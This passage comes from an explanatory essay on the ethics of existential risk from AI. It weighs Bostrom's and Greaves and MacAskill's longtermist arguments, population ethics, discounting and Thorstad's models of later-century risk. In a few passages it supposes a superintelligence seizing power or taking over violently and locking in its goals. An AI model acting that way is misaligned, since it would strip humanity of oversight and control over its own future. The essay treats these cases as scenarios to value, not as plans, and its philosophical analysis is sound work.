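Bostrom was writing about advanced technology in general, but his reasoning applies directly to AI. A ten-year pause that delayed everything after it by ten years would lose one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, the same expected loss as a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk. A utilitarian who accepts these figures should therefore support the pause if it makes survival even slightly more likely, and can almost ignore the wealth and medical progress it postpones.

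Delaying advanced AI can increase existential risk. Suppose that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and that advanced AI would end them. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk, so a pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. A pause could also increase the danger if only the more careful developers observed it. By this argument, a government should compare the risks with and without a pause, and give the lost time very little weight. Someone who expects AI to be equally dangerous whenever it arrives would have no reason to wait.

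The delay justified by a given reduction in risk also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If humanity would last only another thousand years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify at most ten years of delay instead of 10 million, and the benefits of speed would matter again.

Delays in technological progress matter more on a person-affecting view. Bostrom observed in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. If some of them might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of space settlement, extinction would also take away that chance, but so would dying of old age first. Someone with this view would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of delay, whereas a utilitarian who counted all possible people should always choose safety.

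### Strong longtermism

Bostrom's rule is about existential catastrophe. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the broader claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. They define the far future as everything after about a century from now. They separate a claim about which options are best from a claim about what people ought to do, because many moral theories allow people to do less than the best.

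The claim about what is best, *axiological* strong longtermism, has two parts. In the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Every such option also does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind a society or a philanthropist deciding which causes to fund, or a graduate choosing a career. They do not extend the claim to decisions such as where to go shopping.

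To support its claim, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares spending on the far future with one of the best-tested ways of helping people now. Giving out malaria bednets saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper then estimates what $100 would achieve against three long-term dangers, using three figures for the expected number of future lives. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammalian species.

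| Expected lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, only AI work does more good per dollar than bednets. The calculation starts from a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, reducing the risk by one in 100,000. Each $100 would then reduce it by one in a trillion, which is worth 100 lives in expectation if 10¹⁴ are at stake.

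The figure of 0.1% is cautious, since even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. The assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of the catastrophes is much harder to check, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the assumption would have to be nearly 4,000 times too optimistic for bednets to be the better choice. A bigger worry is that the spending might do harm, for instance by making developers confident enough to release dangerous systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think the spending no more likely to help than to do harm.

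AI also suits the argument because it could have lasting effects. The effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable over the centuries, but some states of the world tend to last once they begin. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligence could be another, because a superintelligence would not age and could copy itself indefinitely. It might seize power for its own purposes or inherit it from a dictator who gave it his goals. In either case, work done before it took control could affect how things went for as long as civilisation lasted.

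The other reason is that an AI takeover might not leave the world empty. A ruling AI might create a huge population of people or conscious machines, and safety work could make their lives better. Greaves and MacAskill's argument can therefore appeal to many people who doubt that it matters whether future generations exist, as long as they agree that it matters how well those generations live.

*Deontic* strong longtermism, the claim about what people ought to do, needs another argument. Many people think morality forbids some acts, such as torture, whatever good they would do, and lets people favour themselves and their families. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, no serious prohibition is involved and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, people ought to choose an option close to the best. They compare this with wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries,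 live apart from their families and accept danger. They argue that funding decisions and career choices today meet these conditions. A donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety instead of malaria prevention breaks no promise and pays no more. Greaves and MacAskill do not think their argument would justify atrocities, because the strongest prohibitions may hold even when the stakes are enormous, and because there is nearly always another way to achieve the same long-term good.

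They leave open how much of its income a society should give up for the far future, and say only that rich countries are far below the limit. Their case depends on the problem being neglected. When they wrote, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney address this kind of doubt by distinguishing the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments support from a more expansive form. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

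### Where the main objections apply

Critics accept some parts of this reasoning and reject others. Thorstad uses models of later risks to challenge the premise that humanity can expect a vast future if it survives AI. People with a person-affecting view deny that the absence of future lives is a loss, and those with a pure time preference consider it a smaller loss because they give later lives less weight. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument.

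Others doubt that anyone can predict whether an action will make the far future better or worse, so they question the premise that people can usefully reduce the risk now. Still others object to relying on expected value when it ranks a tiny chance of an enormous benefit above saving many lives for certain, a problem known as fanaticism. Critics of maxipok can accept all five premises but deny that the futures in which humanity survives are similar enough in value to treat alike.

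Two other critics challenge the step from what is best to what people ought to do. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make moral prohibitions and personal freedoms insignificant. Heikkinen argues that the same principle conflicts with moral views that limit or forbid adding up many people's small benefits to outweigh a large benefit to a few.

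## How much people not yet born should count

In Bostrom's argument, possible future lives count as much as present ones. Comparing two ways humanity could die out shows how much depends on this. In the first, everyone alive dies painlessly tonight. In the second, everyone lives out a normal life but nobody has any more children, and the last person dies about a century from now. Both end human history, but only the first cuts anyone's life short.

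### Whether an empty future is a loss

The total view, the best-known impersonal view, ranks outcomes by the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If people alive today have 40 good years left on average, the painless deaths would remove 320 billion years of life. Bostrom's future of 10¹⁶ lives, each lasting a century, contains 10¹⁸ years, and humanity would lose all of them in both cases. On the total view, the painless deaths are therefore worse than the childless century by only about one part in three million.

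The total view also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which most people find very hard to accept. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 units of wellbeing each, have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each, have two trillion, so the total view ranks their world as better.

Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by counting only the wellbeing above a critical level. If the level is 10 units, each of the drab lives counts as minus 9, and the population of ten billion ranks far higher. But then adding a life worth 8 units makes the world worse, even though the person living it is glad to have it, and a future full of such lives would be worse than extinction. Ranking worlds by average wellbeing instead would make whether humanity should continue depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because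 their wellbeing affects the average that future people have to exceed.

The total can also be negative. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) discusses several pessimists, including Benatar, who thinks human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting, and May, who takes seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because of how people treat animals. Mogensen counts every being whose interests matter, so a future with happy humans and enormous numbers of miserable farm animals might be bad overall. Anyone who uses the total view to argue for survival has to predict how good the future will be. Parfit leaned towards optimism, but he claimed only that our descendants *might* make the future very good.

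On a person-affecting view, the childless century is bad only for the people who live through it, who might despair or have nobody to look after them in old age, and the painless deaths are far worse. This verdict is closer to many people's first reaction, but the view runs into Parfit's non-identity problem. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, and any large policy changes both. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, living better for two centuries but leaving later generations much poorer. Conservation would not have been better for those later people, because they would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, using up the resources is worse for nobody.

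The same reasoning applies to lock-in. If AI developers today made a harsh regime permanent, nearly everyone living under it two centuries later would owe their existence to the events that produced it. A strict person-affecting view therefore disregards both whether distant generations exist and how well they live. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle covers the resource case but not extinction, where the numbers differ.

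Someone might instead hold that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome showed why this is hard to maintain. Suppose a child, Ann, could exist with 50 units of wellbeing, exist with 80, or not exist. If both worlds with Ann are exactly as good as the world without her, they are as good as each other. But the world where she has 80 is better, because she is better off in it. One can avoid this contradiction by saying that worlds with and without Ann are not comparable in value. Then a policy that injures living people and also adds new ones may no longer count as worse than doing nothing, because the added people can make the two outcomes incomparable.

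The procreation asymmetry combines two common beliefs: it is wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in agony, but nobody has to conceive a child just because it would be happy. Together, these beliefs may imply that humanity should die out. Suppose that 1% of future lives will be miserable. On Bostrom's figures, that is 10¹⁴ lives. Each is a reason against humanity continuing, while the happy lives are no reason for it. Extinction through a century without births would then be better than survival, and perhaps even extinction through painless deaths would be.

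Mogensen denies that the asymmetry supports giving up having children. A common defence is that happiness can offset suffering even if it gives no reason to create anyone. This is plausible within a single life, since parents need not avoid having a child just because it will sometimes have toothache. It is harder to accept when the happiness and suffering belong to different people, because the person in agony does not benefit from someone else's happiness.

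### Reasons that do not depend on adding up welfare

People can care about humanity's survival without thinking that every additional happy life makes the world better. In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2013) asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. He argues that many projects would lose their point in either scenario. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to work on a treatment that will be ready only after everyone has died.

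If Scheffler is right, people alive today depend on successors they will never meet. A person-affecting view can accommodate this, because the loss falls on the living. The childless century is even worse in this respect than the painless deaths, since people would spend decades knowing that nobody would carry on their work. But the argument supports a few more generations much better than it supports a billion years, because researchers already keep working despite knowing that humanity will end eventually.

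The philosopher Johann Frick argues instead that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art, cultures and natural wonders are. According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Frick holds that responding properly to this value includes being disposed to ensure humanity's survival. On this view, the number of people hardly matters. A world of 4 billion people might preserve everything valuable about humanity that a world of 8 billion does, while either of the two ways of dying out would destroy it.

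Fanciullo objects that theories which add a value of this kind to the value of people's welfare inevitably face conflicts between the two. Suppose that humanity could survive only if nearly everyone lived in misery. If humanity's own value were great enough to justify survival on those terms, people would have to suffer for the sake of the species. If any serious loss of welfare outweighed humanity's own value, that value would add little to the case for survival. A defender could reply that the value is large but limited, but would then have to specify how large it is.

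Other philosophers find the reason in what earlier generations began. Bostrom quotes Robert Adams, who describes the human future as a vast shared project, including science, the arts and the search for a more just society, to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom adds that people may have a duty to look after what their ancestors passed on. These reasons don't depend on possible people having a claim to exist, because people owe the loyalty to a project already under way and to those who built it.

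In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humanity has a duty to continue existing, in a form that is still genuinely human. He thought that modern technology had changed ethics by giving people power over whether there would be any future humans. His model for this duty was a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges the adults around it to act. He did not, however, think that possible individuals have a right to be born. He concluded that no one may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, and that when so much is at stake, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success.

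Jonas's rule is clear when someone proposes a risky technology for the sake of greater wealth. It helps less when refusing the technology is also dangerous, for instance because AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Either choice would then risk human extinction, so a government would have to compare the probabilities after all.

None of these philosophers offers a figure to multiply by a probability. Their arguments can justify a great deal of effort to prevent extinction, but unlike Bostrom's calculation, they do not imply that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost everything else.

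### What a possible person could object to

Contractualists ask whether people could justify an action to each person it affects. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible only if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only to what a principle would do to them personally, so nobody can object that it would reduce the world's total wellbeing.

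In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, which concern existing people. Painless deaths would still be wrong, because they would take away 8 billion people's remaining years. A century without births would be wrong only if it harmed the living, for example through despair or forced sterilisation, and not if everyone chose it freely and was content.

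In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence, though nothing in either theory requires it. If they are right, a contractualist could object to the childless century on behalf of everyone who would miss out on life. But then a couple who stopped at two children would also face a complaint from the third child they could have had. To avoid a duty to have as many children as possible, a contractualist would have to show that the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood usually outweigh a possible person's claim to a whole life.

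Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, sets aside the non-identity problem and supposes that future people can complain just as living people can, but still finds their complaints too weak. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe killing a country's 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But it raises each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment makes each patient almost certain to survive. A contractualist who compares individual complaints without adding them up has to help the patients.

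The research would save 50 people only in expectation. The catastrophe kills either everyone or no one, so in no possible outcome are there 50 people saved by the research whose complaints are as strong as the patients'. As Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, there are instead 100 million complaints of death, which a contractualist must discount because the research is so unlikely to make a difference. Her conclusion therefore holds both *ex ante*, when a contractualist looks at each person's prospects, and *ex post*, when they look at the harms that somebody would actually suffer.

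The same reasoning seems to rule out sensible precautions. If a volcano had a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city, protecting the city would save 5,000 expected lives, yet the contractualist would apparently have to treat a single dying patient instead. Curran admits that this is hard to accept, but replies that earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans reliably save lives in a disaster, so a government that protects enough places for long enough can expect to save someone. But she thinks that efforts to help the far future are unlikely to succeed, because people cannot reliably control what happens then, and that waiting longer does not improve their chances. She suggests that contractualists look for benefits they can be confident of providing, such as money left in trust, though these may be too small to outweigh saving a life now.

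How far this counts against AI safety measures depends on whether the people they would harm can be identified in advance. The measure described earlier cuts everyone's risk of death from 2% to 1% but causes 20 million deaths by slowing medical research. If nobody can tell who those 20 million will be, each of the 8 billion people alive accepts a 0.25% chance of dying in return for a reduction of one percentage point, so everyone has a self-interested reason to agree. But if the 20 million are patients whose treatment the government would cancel, each can complain that the measure will almost certainly kill them, and no one on the other side has as strong a complaint.

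### Whether later lives should count for less

Economists usually discount future benefits, for reasons that are easy to confuse. A government might value $100 in 2126 less than $100 today because people will probably be richer by then and need it less. That is a reason to discount money, but it doesn't make anyone's life less important. The government might also allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to receive the benefit. The *Stern Review* (2006), a British report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year for this risk, which implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction per century. A third reason, pure time preference, means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive and its recipient is no richer.

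At a pure time preference rate of *r*, a life *t* years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of a life today, and it takes about 440 million lives 2,000 years from now to equal one life today. Bostrom's future of 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years has ten million births a year. Discounted at 1%, the billion years count for only as much as about 100 undiscounted years, so the future is worth about a billion present lives. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth about ten million lives in future generations, down from a hundred trillion without discounting. The same reduction saves 80 million expected lives among people alive today, so the present generation counts for more than all future ones.

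A 1% annual chance of extinction would reduce the expected number of future lives in just the same way, but it is a prediction, and people can change it. If a policy makes extinction less likely, it lowers the rate itself. An analyst who keeps the rate fixed will leave out the very benefit that the policy was meant to achieve, and one who has already included later dangers in a hazard rate must not discount for them again. (Discounting also affects Bostrom's later calculations of when to build superintelligence and Jones's estimate of what future generations add to the case for spending on prevention.)

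The economist Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Pain does not hurt less because it happens later or further away. A ruler in 1526 who applied a pure time preference of 1% a year would have thought it worth killing a hundred people in 2026 to save one of his subjects.

Without any discounting, however, the present generation might have to make enormous sacrifices. If giving up a dollar now produced a benefit of one cent a year for ever, it would pay for itself after a century, and so would giving up the next dollar. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that people could not be morally required to give up so much, and that they may favour themselves and those close to them. Parfit accepted that people may care more about their own children and grandchildren, but he did not think this could justify giving strangers in 2600 less weight than strangers in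 2500, or harming either group. His reply is convincing, because it makes more sense to limit how much one generation must give up than to count its descendants for less.

A more recent proposal bases the weight on relationships instead of dates. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) suggests that an agent should care about others according to how much of the agent's own "pattern" they carry, such as memories, values and shared history. Information degrades as people or machines pass it on, so this connection tends to fade over time without anyone choosing a discount rate. But it need not fade steadily. The agent's devoted follower three centuries from now might count for more than a stranger alive today, which will not satisfy people who think strangers deserve equal concern.

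### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Someone who is unsure which of these views is correct could act on whichever seems most likely. A person who was 51% confident in a person-affecting view would then give possible people no weight.

Another option is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and average the views' valuations, weighted by each view's probability. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to the person-affecting view and 10% to the total view. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 80 million lives on the person-affecting view and about 10¹⁴ on the total view, so the average is about 10¹³. The view with the largest numbers nearly always determines the result, however unlikely it is. The method also assumes that a life has the same value on both views, and philosophers have no agreed way to check this.

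Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates for the total view, with a tenth of the seats, would not control every decision, but they could give way on issues that mattered less to them in return for votes to prevent extinction. Most of the other delegates would also want to prevent it for the sake of people alive now, so the parliament would probably spend a lot on prevention, but not everything.

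All three methods favour the safety measure that would result in 20 million deaths, because it saves 80 million expected lives even if only living people count. If it would instead result in 200 million deaths, a person who follows the person-affecting view should reject it, while averaging still favours it because of future generations. In the imaginary parliament, the measure's supporters would have to find concessions valuable enough to win over the majority.

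Bostrom thinks moral uncertainty is itself a reason to prevent existential catastrophe. People who survive can learn more about what is valuable and change course, but nobody can reverse extinction. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful but was a terrible mistake, so it would be better to become wiser before choosing. This argument works only if later generations remain free to act on what they learn, so it is also a reason to avoid lock-in. It will not persuade someone who expects the future to contain mostly suffering, because survival also leaves people free to create much more of it.

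### When the successors are machines

Suppose that humanity dies out in either of the two ways, but conscious AI systems with good lives take its place. Whether this counts as human extinction depends on what "humanity" means, and *'Humanity'* (Finneron-Burns, 2024) finds no clear agreement among philosophers. Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that began on Earth, so he would not always regard the end of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe. He thinks it might even be a catastrophe if people could never change into something better.

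Mogensen considers a future in which no human bodies remain but billions of minds run on computers. These minds began as scans of human brains and still think much as people do, so it seems natural to call them human in some sense. Whether stranger minds would also count depends on why one cares about human survival. People who want to preserve what already exists will look for physical and mental similarity. People who care more about which values guide the future could accept very alien descendants, as long as they had good reason to endorse each change along the way. Centuries of voluntary modification might meet that condition, but a violent takeover by AI would not, even if the AI systems then lived well.

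The interests of future digital minds count only if those minds have moral status, meaning that they or their interests matter in their own right. According to Mogensen, many philosophers think moral status requires sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Some think consciousness could be enough without such experiences, and others think preferences could be enough without consciousness. An AI system that wanted things but felt nothing would therefore have moral status on some views but not on others. Philosophers also disagree about whether similar pains matter equally in every being that has moral status.

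If the AI systems do have wellbeing, a supporter of the total view may welcome them. Hendrycks compares a billion people living deeply fulfilled lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The AIs have more total wellbeing unless each human life contains at least 100,000 times as much as an AI's. He thinks officials would betray their own community by replacing it on these grounds, and that they should instead weight each being's wellbeing by how connected that being is to the community's existing pattern.

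In his preferred version of this formula, a trait's weight is divided equally among everyone who has it. If a trait makes up 1% of the pattern and *n* beings have it, each gets 1%/*n*. The trait then contributes 1% of the *average* wellbeing of those who have it, however many there are. Adding trillions of barely happy AIs lowers the average and so makes the outcome worse. An AI would gain weight by building up its own history and relationships with people.

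Weighting individuals by how much of a community's history they share blocks the replacement of humanity by generic AIs. Disturbingly, the community would also give little weight in its decisions to people in distant countries who share little of that history. A community of AIs that followed the same formula could give us equally little weight.

Other views distinguish between a violent replacement and a voluntary one. If AI systems killed everyone, contractualists and people with a person-affecting view would object on behalf of the 8 billion victims, however happy the AIs were. If people chose to have no children and were content to leave the world to AI, neither group would have much to object to. Frick could still object that something irreplaceable had been lost. On Scheffler's account, whether people had reason to object would depend on their projects. A mathematician might be glad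 for AI successors to continue her work, but they would be no use to someone trying to cure human diseases.

Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI system is conscious, so Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed applies here too. A supporter of the total view should accept a long delay for even a slightly better chance that AI successors will be conscious and live well, unless waiting adds other dangers.

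## How risks in later centuries change the value of reducing risk now

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that once humanity survives the present danger, nothing else will destroy it for a billion years. Many people who worry about existential risk have reason to doubt this, because they think new technology has made the world dangerous, and later centuries will bring more new technology. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects the danger to continue should value preventing a catastrophe now much less. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, so he is addressing people who share Bostrom's ethics.

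### The Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

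If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999*v*.

Suppose every century carries the same existential risk *r*, and each century survived has value *v*. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing later risks, raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, a total of *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. For example, halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty, so each is worth half a century.

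A pessimist therefore has no more reason than an optimist to support a policy that halves this century's risk. Even eliminating that risk is worth only as much as one century. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism makes it less valuable. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%. A pessimist can still reply that large, neglected risks are often cheaper to reduce, but the size of the risk does not establish that.

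Future centuries might be better than this one, with more people or happier lives. Thorstad considers two ways the value of each century could grow. If growth is linear, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and the policy is worth *fv*/*r*. If it is quadratic, the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much, and the policy is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

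| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |

Growth helps the optimist much more than the pessimist, because most of the added value lies in centuries that the pessimist doesn't expect humanity to reach. A policy with permanent effects doesn't help the pessimist much either. If the risk would otherwise be 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. A 90% cut in every century would be worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to think of a policy that could achieve this.

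The model's century-long periods are also too long to represent AI timelines, as Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* notes. Analysts can use years instead, but the level of risk still cancels out, so removing one year's risk is worth one year of human existence if the risk is the same every year.

### The time of perils

The pessimist's best hope is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they learn to control their technology, and that those that survive this stage become safe. If this is right, humanity is living through a time of perils.

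Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 20% next century, and 0.01% per century from then on. A policy cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Humanity would still have only an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so the policy raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 percentage points. Reaching safety is worth 9,999*v*, so the policy is worth about 160*v*, or about 1,600 times as much as in the Simple Model.

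If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, humanity has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the 19 that follow this one. The policy then raises the chance of reaching safety by about 0.03 percentage points and is worth about 3*v*. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the policy is worth 0.1*v*, the same as if safety never came. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces the same danger every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

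The later risk also has to be extremely low. With a two-century peril, the policy is worth 160*v* if the later risk is 0.01% per century, 16*v* if it is 0.1%, and 1.6*v* if it is 1%. (Thorstad's text gives 160*v* for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give it for 0.01%.) Even a risk that sounds tiny can be too high. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that with a risk of one in 10,000 a *year*, the chance of surviving a million years is about 10⁻⁴³. That risk is about 1% per century, so the policy would be worth only 1.6*v*.

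### Three mistakes in the usual calculations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates, beginning with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The claim holds only for *cumulative* risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk would have to be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that some pessimists expect this century.

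A reduction that looks tiny may therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, most of which later generations would have to make. People today can reduce this century's risk but can do very little about the risk a million years from now. Bostrom could reply that his calculation works if humanity will be safe once it gets past the present danger. This reply assumes a version of the time of perils hypothesis in which almost no risk remains afterward.

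Thorstad also objects that analysts ignore background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the risk of biological catastrophe is 2% per century, their method puts the cost at about 12 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad adds other dangers, so that the total risk is 20% per century, and the cost rises to $50. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $250. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so they are the better use of money only in this last case.

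A government that prevented an AI catastrophe but did nothing about engineered pandemics would be saving a future that a pandemic might soon end. Its spending on either risk would make its spending on the other more valuable.

The remaining mistake is to assume that humanity will have as many people as its environment can support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average worldwide, down from more than five in 1965, and many demographers expect the population to peak this century and then fall. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If 30 billion is right, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save 300 million future lives in expectation, less than four times the 80 million it would save among people alive today. Some researchers add that wars and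 famines could then matter much more relative to extinction, because their effect on the number of future people might be within a factor of ten or a hundred of extinction's.

High risk in later centuries would still make reducing risk now less valuable if humanity settled space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity starts spreading at a tenth of the speed of light after a thousand years, and spending on extinction risk does more good than spending on global health if the later risk is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad objects that settlers would have little reason to leave a planet until it was crowded. If they took a thousand years to fill each planet before travelling another five light-years, humanity would spread twenty times more slowly, and the later risk would have to be below 0.145% per century.

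Demographers cannot know how many children people will want in a thousand years, and even a small chance of a large population changes the result. Someone who gives the low projection a 99% probability and Bostrom's figure 1% should still expect 10¹⁴ future lives, before allowing for other risks. Thorstad also leaves digital minds out of his estimate. The number of digital minds would not depend on how many children women wanted, so he gives little reason to think there would be few.

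### Could aligned superintelligence end the peril?

The time of perils hypothesis would answer much of Thorstad's argument, but its defenders have to explain why risk would fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord thinks this might include greater unity between countries. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. A world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as any of their governments does, so it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. But this limits only how much more a united world would care about preventing extinction. Some risks, such as arms races, exist because countries compete, and unity might nearly eliminate them.

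Other people hope that settling space will make humanity safe. Thorstad points out that colonies would mainly protect people from natural disasters, and Ord puts the natural existential risk for the next century at only one in 10,000. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light-years apart might be safer, but they would take millennia to build, and a period of high risk that long would do little to support the pessimist's case for reducing risk now.

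Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk, but he sets this case aside. This is a large omission, because many people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe also hope that AI will make the world safe afterwards. An aligned superintelligence, one whose goals match what people want, might detect a new pathogen in hours and design a vaccine within days. It might also verify arms treaties that no country could verify alone. Unlike wiser voters or Martian colonies, it could act against nearly all human-made dangers at once. It would have to remove almost all of them to bring the risk down from 20% to 0.01%, since 0.01% is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone.

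Alignment alone would not achieve this. Suppose thousands of people own powerful AI systems that do exactly what they are told. If one of them wants to build a pandemic weapon, their system will help, and everyone else will need defences that work every time. A single system or alliance could ban such weapons and enforce the ban, but whoever controlled it would have enormous power, and a mistake in its goals could become permanent. The protection would also have to last, because a later risk of 0.01% per century greatly raises the value of reducing risk now only if it stays that low for thousands of centuries.

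A rough calculation shows how the value of reducing risk now depends on the chance of later safety. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of extinction this century. If humanity survives, there is a 10% chance that AI then reduces the risk to 0.01% per century; otherwise the risk stays at 20%. A policy that cuts this century's risk by two percentage points is then worth about 20*v*. If the chance of that later reduction is only 1%, the policy is worth about 2*v*, still twenty times its value in the Simple Model. Anyone who thinks that preventing an AI catastrophe is astronomically important should therefore estimate the chance of safety afterwards as well as the chance of catastrophe.

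### Growing rich enough to be safe

Economic growth might also make humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If the risk never falls towards zero as technology advances, a catastrophe will eventually happen, however fast progress is. If the risk falls quickly enough, faster progress makes a catastrophe less likely, because humanity spends less time at the dangerous levels of technology. Suppose it takes a hundred years to reach safety, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each year. The chance of a catastrophe on the way is 9.5%. If humanity makes the same progress in fifty years, with the same yearly risk, the chance is 4.9%.

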